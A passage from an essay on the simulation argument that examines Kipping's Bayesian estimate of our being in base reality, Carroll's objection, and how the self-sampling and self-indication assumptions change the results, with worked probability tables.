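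Kipping's tree has the opposite problem. He counts all the worlds that will ever exist and divides them into those that simulate other worlds at some time and those that never do. We know only that our world has not done so yet, so it could belong to either group. Kipping nevertheless treats it as a world that never will, and infers that if the tree exists, we cannot be in its base reality. Later in the paper he asks what would follow if we began running simulations "tomorrow", but in a count over all time, a world that will start tomorrow already belongs to the simulating group.

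Correcting this changes his result only slightly, because our not having simulated a world was weak evidence to begin with. If half the people in the 111 simulating worlds are again early, the share of people in the tree of 1,111 worlds who can say "not yet" rises from 90% to 95%, and the probability of base reality falls from 52.6% to 51.3%. If everyone we count is early, it falls to 50.05%, the figure Kipping gets when he leaves that evidence out.

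Kipping knew of a version that takes time into account. In *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), William Poundstone distinguishes between people, simulated or not, who live before the invention of simulation technology and those who live after it. Kipping avoids this distinction partly because it requires counting individuals, and philosophers disagree about which ones to count. He also objects that Poundstone must assume civilisations last so long after the invention that most ancestor simulations show the later period.

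The distinction does not need that assumption, since the share of early people can take any value. In numbers of people, Kipping's 52.6% corresponds to a share of zero, with practically everyone in a simulating world living after the invention. That is an extreme form of the assumption he wanted to avoid.

### Carroll's contradiction

If a large tree exists, we will probably never simulate a world. In the tree where half the people are early, about 95% of those who have not yet simulated a world live in the bottom layer, where nobody will ever have enough computing power to do it. The physicist Sean Carroll used this as an objection to the whole argument in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016).

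People who think we probably live in a simulation usually begin with how easy it is to imagine simulating a civilisation. They infer that many simulated civilisations exist, and add that we should assume we are typical observers. But typical observers live in the bottom layer, where no one can simulate a civilisation. The argument therefore starts from the idea that such simulations are fairly easy and ends by implying that we could never run one. Carroll concludes that one of the premises must be false. He has some doubts about how easy the simulations are, but he mainly objects to the assumption that we are typical, which he calls "more or less completely without justification". He accepts that assumption for a group whose members are basically all the same, but not for a varied group when we know something specific about our own place in it.

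Kipping replies that people in the bottom layer could still write very detailed simulations that fall just short of producing consciousness. They would think it possible to simulate conscious beings and would arrive at Bostrom's trilemma just as we do. He says this "somewhat" dissolves the contradiction.

It explains why people in the bottom layer would believe that somebody can simulate conscious beings, but not whether they have good grounds for believing it. The belief is consistent with their being unable to do so themselves, and it must be true because the bottom layer is itself a simulation. But we believe it because our own computers seem likely to simulate conscious beings one day. In the bottom layer that expectation is wrong, so its inhabitants would be right about the worlds above them for a bad reason.

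Carroll later raised a related worry with Bostrom in the podcast interview *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*. Carroll suggested that because crude simulations need fewer resources than detailed ones, most observers should find themselves in "the clunkiest versions of reality". Bostrom answered that the number of simulations also depends on what simulators want from them, and that the most common purposes might require more than minimal detail.

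### Two rules for counting observers

Kipping's calculation and the chain both rest on two assumptions. The first is that our existence is equally likely under every hypothesis, however many people would exist if it were true. The second, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, is that we should reason as if we were a random member of whatever population exists. In his example, a hundred people wake up in a hundred rooms, of which 90 are blue on the outside and 10 are red. Each person should be 90% confident that their own room is blue.

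Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. To apply it, we multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers that would exist if it were true. If every world has the same population, we can multiply by the number of worlds instead.

This changes Kipping's result completely. If we follow him in treating our world as permanently childless, the physical hypothesis offers one world we could be in. The simulation hypothesis offers 1,000, none of which is base reality. With even priors, the probability of base reality is:

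(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1,000) = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%

Kipping says his results would hardly change if he counted people instead of worlds. That is true under self-sampling if the worlds have similar populations, but not under self-indication.

In the chain, self-indication happens to give Tyson's answer. The single world is childless, and a chain of any length also contains exactly one childless world. With even priors, the two theories are therefore equally likely, and the probability that we are in base reality is 50%. Tyson did not argue this way, and the result depends on reading "not yet" as "never".

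The next table gives the probability that we are in base reality under both rules, assuming even priors and equal populations. The top row shows the case where "not yet" means "never".

| Share of early people in simulating worlds | Chain of ten, self-sampling | Chain of ten, self-indication | Tree of 1,111, self-sampling | Tree of 1,111, self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 50% | 52.6% | 0.10% |
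| Half | 68% | 23% | 51.3% | 0.14% |
| All | 55% | 18% | 50.05% | 0.18% |

Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Bostrom argues against self-indication by imagining physicists who have narrowed the options to two theories, under one of which there are a trillion times as many observers as under the other. A cheap experiment would decide between the theories, but a "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother, saying that the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely.

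Self-sampling leads to the Doomsday argument, which Gott helped to originate. According to this argument, if humanity lasts for millions of years, we are among the very first humans. That would be surprising, so humanity probably will not last that long. The chain gives base reality a probability above 55% for the same kind of reason, since we are among the early people and so there are probably few late ones. Bostrom is "rather doubtful" that the Doomsday argument is sound. He imagines that Adam resolves to have children, and so found a race of billions, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. By self-sampling, Adam should be almost sure that the deer will come, because otherwise he would be one of the first two humans among billions.

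Bostrom is reluctant to adopt either rule. He has explored leaving out observers who differ too much from us, such as future people who know that humanity survived this century. If we leave out everyone who lives after the first simulation, self-sampling gives the result in the bottom row of the table, where Tyson's observation has no effect.

Thomas reaches a high probability of simulation from a different starting point. He compares only people living on something like 21st-century Earth, none of whom have simulated a world. Suppose that *if we are in base reality*, there is a 10% chance that 100 such people will be simulated for every original, and a 90% chance that none will. The expected ratio of simulated people to originals is then 10 to 1, and Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated are at least that high. Someone reasoning as Kipping does would instead use 10% as the prior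 for the hypothesis with simulations, and find only about a 9.9% probability that we are simulated. Thomas treats the 10% forecast as conditional on our being in base reality. His reason is that our evidence is about the world that would run the simulations only if we are in base reality.

### What happens to the trilemma

We do not yet have the means to simulate a world, so our not having done so is very little evidence about either of Bostrom's first two propositions. It could become evidence if we gained the means and still ran no simulations. Suppose that 90% of the civilisations that ever run ancestor simulations do so within 10,000 years of being able to, and that ours has a 50% chance of ever running any. If we then had the means for 10,000 years and ran none, that chance should fall to about 9%. This would be some support for the second proposition, that posthuman civilisations lose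 interest. Dying out before we had the means would support the first.

Even if we never manage to simulate a world, our failure would be ambiguous. If simulators stop simulated civilisations from running simulations, nearly every simulated civilisation fails too, and our failure would fit the third proposition as well as the second.

Bostrom's FAQ describes how evidence would shift belief among the three propositions. If we discovered a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, the first would become more likely and the other two less likely. If we came close to technological maturity and saw no such danger, the opposite would happen. In both cases, the claim that at least one of the three is true would stand. Anyone who rejects that claim has to challenge its assumptions about consciousness and computing power, and the fact that we haven't simulated anyone yet refutes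 neither.

### If we did simulate a world

Bostrom and Kipping both hold that running our own simulations would make it very likely that we are simulated. Thomas disputes this with an example. Suppose that base reality runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of these runs 100 more, which run none. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 run simulations. Simulated people therefore have only about a 1% chance of living in a world that runs any, whereas people in base reality are certain to. Anyone who already believed in this arrangement and then found simulations in their own world should raise their probability of being in base reality from 1 in 10,101 to 1 in 101. Thomas credits the point to Peter Lewis, whose *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013) nonetheless defends the simulation argument.

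The same is true of Kipping's tree. Within it, running simulations raises the probability that we are in base reality from 1 in 1,111 to 1 in 111, or about 0.9%. The overall probability falls to that figure only because running simulations rules out the physical hypothesis and his model has no other hypothesis to replace it.

Suppose we add a smaller tree, in which base reality runs ten simulations and stops them from running their own. The physical hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, and each tree has a prior of 1/4. Before we run any simulations, the probability that we are in base reality is about 52%. Running them rules out the physical hypothesis but barely changes the odds between the trees, since about one world in ten runs simulations in the large tree and one in eleven does in the small one. Only base reality runs simulations in the small tree, so the probability that we are in base reality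 ends at about 48% rather than 0.9%.

Harris makes the same point without numbers. If we succeeded in simulating a world, that would be evidence against our being in a simulation that prevents further simulations, and evidence for our being in one that allows them. Harris thinks simulators would have good reason to prevent further simulations, so our success would be some evidence that we are not simulated.

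Brian Eggleston, in a review of Bostrom's paper, raises the further difficulty that our own descendants cannot be our simulators. If we are simulated, a civilisation in some other world must have simulated worlds before us. This does not refute Bostrom, because people in an ancestor simulation cannot tell that they are copies, and the descendants of the people they were copied from could be running the simulation. But once we were running simulations ourselves, we would know that we were not inside them. They would be evidence that we are simulated only if our success made it more likely that another civilisation had succeeded before us.

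In *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025, revised September 2026), Cannon argues that technologies tend to appear repeatedly among civilisations with similar physics, so if we can simulate worlds, earlier civilisations probably could too. This gives our success some bearing on theirs. But Cannon's formula takes the existence of earlier human-like worlds as given, and if we are simulated, we cannot check that the physics outside resembles our own.
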